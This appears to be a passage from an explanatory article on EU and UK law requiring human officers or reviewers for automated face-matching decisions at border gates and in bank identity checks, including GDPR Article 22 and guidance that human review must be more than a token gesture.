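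At the EU's borders, the duty to have an officer at the gates comes from older law. Frontex notes that the Schengen Borders Code makes border guards responsible for border checks, and concludes that gates can't lawfully run without an official monitoring them. Under an EU regulation on passports, a failed match doesn't in itself make a passport invalid for crossing the border, so someone has to decide what happens to a traveller the software rejects. Neither rule requires an officer to compare the faces of travellers the gate accepts.

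Data protection law matters more for banks and other private companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Suppose a bank's software refuses to open an account because a customer's selfie doesn't match her identity card. If the refusal affects her seriously enough, the bank needs one of the legal grounds the regulation allows, and those grounds are narrower when the decision uses biometric data. If the bank relies on her consent or on a contract, she can also give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of these rules but kept the right to contest a significant automated decision and have a person review it.

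A company can avoid the restriction by having a person make the decision, but that person must do more than approve the software's decision. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that a token gesture isn't enough. In the experiments, people with an accurate algorithm would usually have done better by copying every displayed decision, but a bank employee who did that would hardly count as a human decision-maker.
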